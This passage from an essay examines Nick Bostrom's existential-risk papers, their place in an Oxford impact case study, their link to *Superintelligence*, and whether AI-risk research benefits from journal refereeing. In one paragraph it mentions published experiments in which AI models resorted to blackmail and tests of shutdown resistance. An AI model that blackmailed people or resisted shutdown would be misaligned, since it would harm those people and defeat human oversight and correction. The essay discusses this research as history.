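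None of the three articles is on the list, which consists of a short piece in *Nature* that Bostrom wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark, a collection on global catastrophic risks that he edited with Ćirković, a book chapter on the future of humanity, and a paper in *Risk Analysis* with Ćirković and Sandberg. The last argues that people may underestimate how likely some catastrophes are because nobody would be around to observe a past in which they had happened. It won the journal's award for the best paper of the year, which is better evidence of its quality than the journal's name.

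Oxford did not explain the selection. The articles of 2012 and 2013 may have been too recent to have influenced anybody outside universities, but "Astronomical Waste" was ten years old. Its subject, the lives lost because nobody has settled the Virgo Supercluster, might have seemed unlikely to persuade assessors interested in public policy. Still, the case study defines existential risk in exactly the words of the 2013 article, so it includes that article's central idea despite leaving out the article.

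Where a work was published is a weak reason to trust its argument, even for the works on the list. The *Nature* piece fits on one page, and the case study refers readers to Bostrom's personal website for an expanded version. Publication in *Nature* therefore lent credibility only to the summary, and readers who wanted the full reasoning had to rely on a text the journal had not published.

Most of the influence the case study describes came through personal advice and the press. Bostrom had advised insurers, an arms manufacturer and a forum run by the US State Department. Amlin, an insurance company, was impressed enough to put £900,000 toward joint research on systemic risk. A BBC news article about his work in April 2013 had 1.2 million readers in a day. His journal papers may have helped make him someone insurers and the BBC would call, which is roughly what Oxford was claiming. But the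 case study gives no example of an official who read one of the papers and changed a policy.

### The article and the book

The theses of "The Superintelligent Will" reached a far larger audience in 2014 through *Superintelligence*, which has a chapter of the same name. An early manuscript of the book was already circulating nine months before Bostrom spoke in Thessaloniki, so the book did not begin as an expansion of the article.

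Sandberg recalls that a study group at the institute discussed the book while Bostrom was writing it, and that these discussions produced research papers along the way. "The Superintelligent Will" may have been one of them. If so, referees tested part of the book's argument before the rest was public. They would not have tested the book's further claim that existential catastrophe could be the default outcome, because Bostrom did not make that claim in the article.

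The book became a bestseller and drew long reviews. Goertzel's article "Superintelligence" (2015) devoted 33 pages in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* to the book and related work, including a collection of Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts. Goertzel, who ran an AI company, objected in part to what he saw as a case for heavily regulating AI research and perhaps restricting it to a few government-approved researchers. By then, an article in a journal that described itself as peer-reviewed could treat blog posts as literature that needed an answer.

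The article kept one advantage over the book in being short and stating its two claims as named theses. Most of the philosophers who later attacked orthogonality or instrumental convergence quoted those formulations and argued over their wording, such as whether "likely to be pursued" follows from "useful". People who disagreed with the roadmap instead replaced its estimates with better ones, as Sandberg did in 2014 and a larger group did in 2025. Neither form of serious engagement seems to depend much on refereeing. Philosophers could have attacked two named theses in a technical report just as well, though fewer of them would have come across it.

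### Does research on AI risk need journals?

Much of the later research on these questions was published outside journals. Anthropic self-published its blackmail experiments, and two Google DeepMind researchers used an online post to question the tests of shutdown resistance. People disagree about whether this is a sensible way to run a field, and each side can find some support in the history of Bostrom's papers.

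The obvious argument for publishing directly is speed. Readers had the second draft of the 2013 article 14 months before the journal printed it. The shutdown tests and the main challenge to them came out in the same year. But Müller and Cannon's objection to the orthogonality thesis appeared nine years after the thesis, and Gallow's paper on convergence appeared 12 years after it. Slow refereeing explains only part of these delays, since few philosophers were interested in the subject in 2012. Still, a test of a particular AI model may be out of date by the time a journal accepts it.

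Work published directly can also receive criticism. Armstrong posted a draft of his defense of the orthogonality thesis online, asked for comments and said he hoped to publish it formally. In 2026, Bostrom publicly answered objections to his paper on the timing of superintelligence, so anyone could judge his replies, whereas journals normally keep referees' reports private.

One argument for refereeing is that authors rarely choose their harshest readers, while an editor can send a paper to somebody who thinks the whole subject is misguided. Sandberg, Ord and Rebecca Roache are acknowledged in both the 2012 and the 2013 articles, and all three had worked with Bostrom at the institute. They may have been severe critics in private, but colleagues tend to share assumptions. People who follow a forum about AI risk have usually decided already that the risk deserves attention. The post that announced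 Bostrom's 2011 draft was three sentences long and contained no criticism.

Bostrom's 2013 article contains a good argument for wanting such readers, although he used it for another purpose. He borrowed it from a paper by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg on how to treat calculations of very small risks. Suppose that an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the real chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about

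0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. That is a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. If better checking reduced the chance of a serious flaw to 1 in 10,000, the overall risk would fall to about one in ten million. Improving the original calculation would achieve almost nothing by comparison.

The same reasoning applies to arguments that a danger is large. When someone multiplies a small probability by 10⁵² lives, the chance that the argument contains a mistake is far greater than that probability. So the people who make the most ambitious claims have the most to gain from hostile readers, and it is a pity that many of them have treated journals mainly as a source of respectability.

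Ordinary refereeing would provide only part of the checking these papers need. A moral philosopher can judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but an astronomer would have to check the astronomy and someone would have to redo the arithmetic. The 2013 article had been online for a year, had a dozen named readers, and went to a journal with a policy of rigorous review, but its worst miscalculation still got through. Redoing that calculation takes about five minutes, but apparently it was nobody's job.
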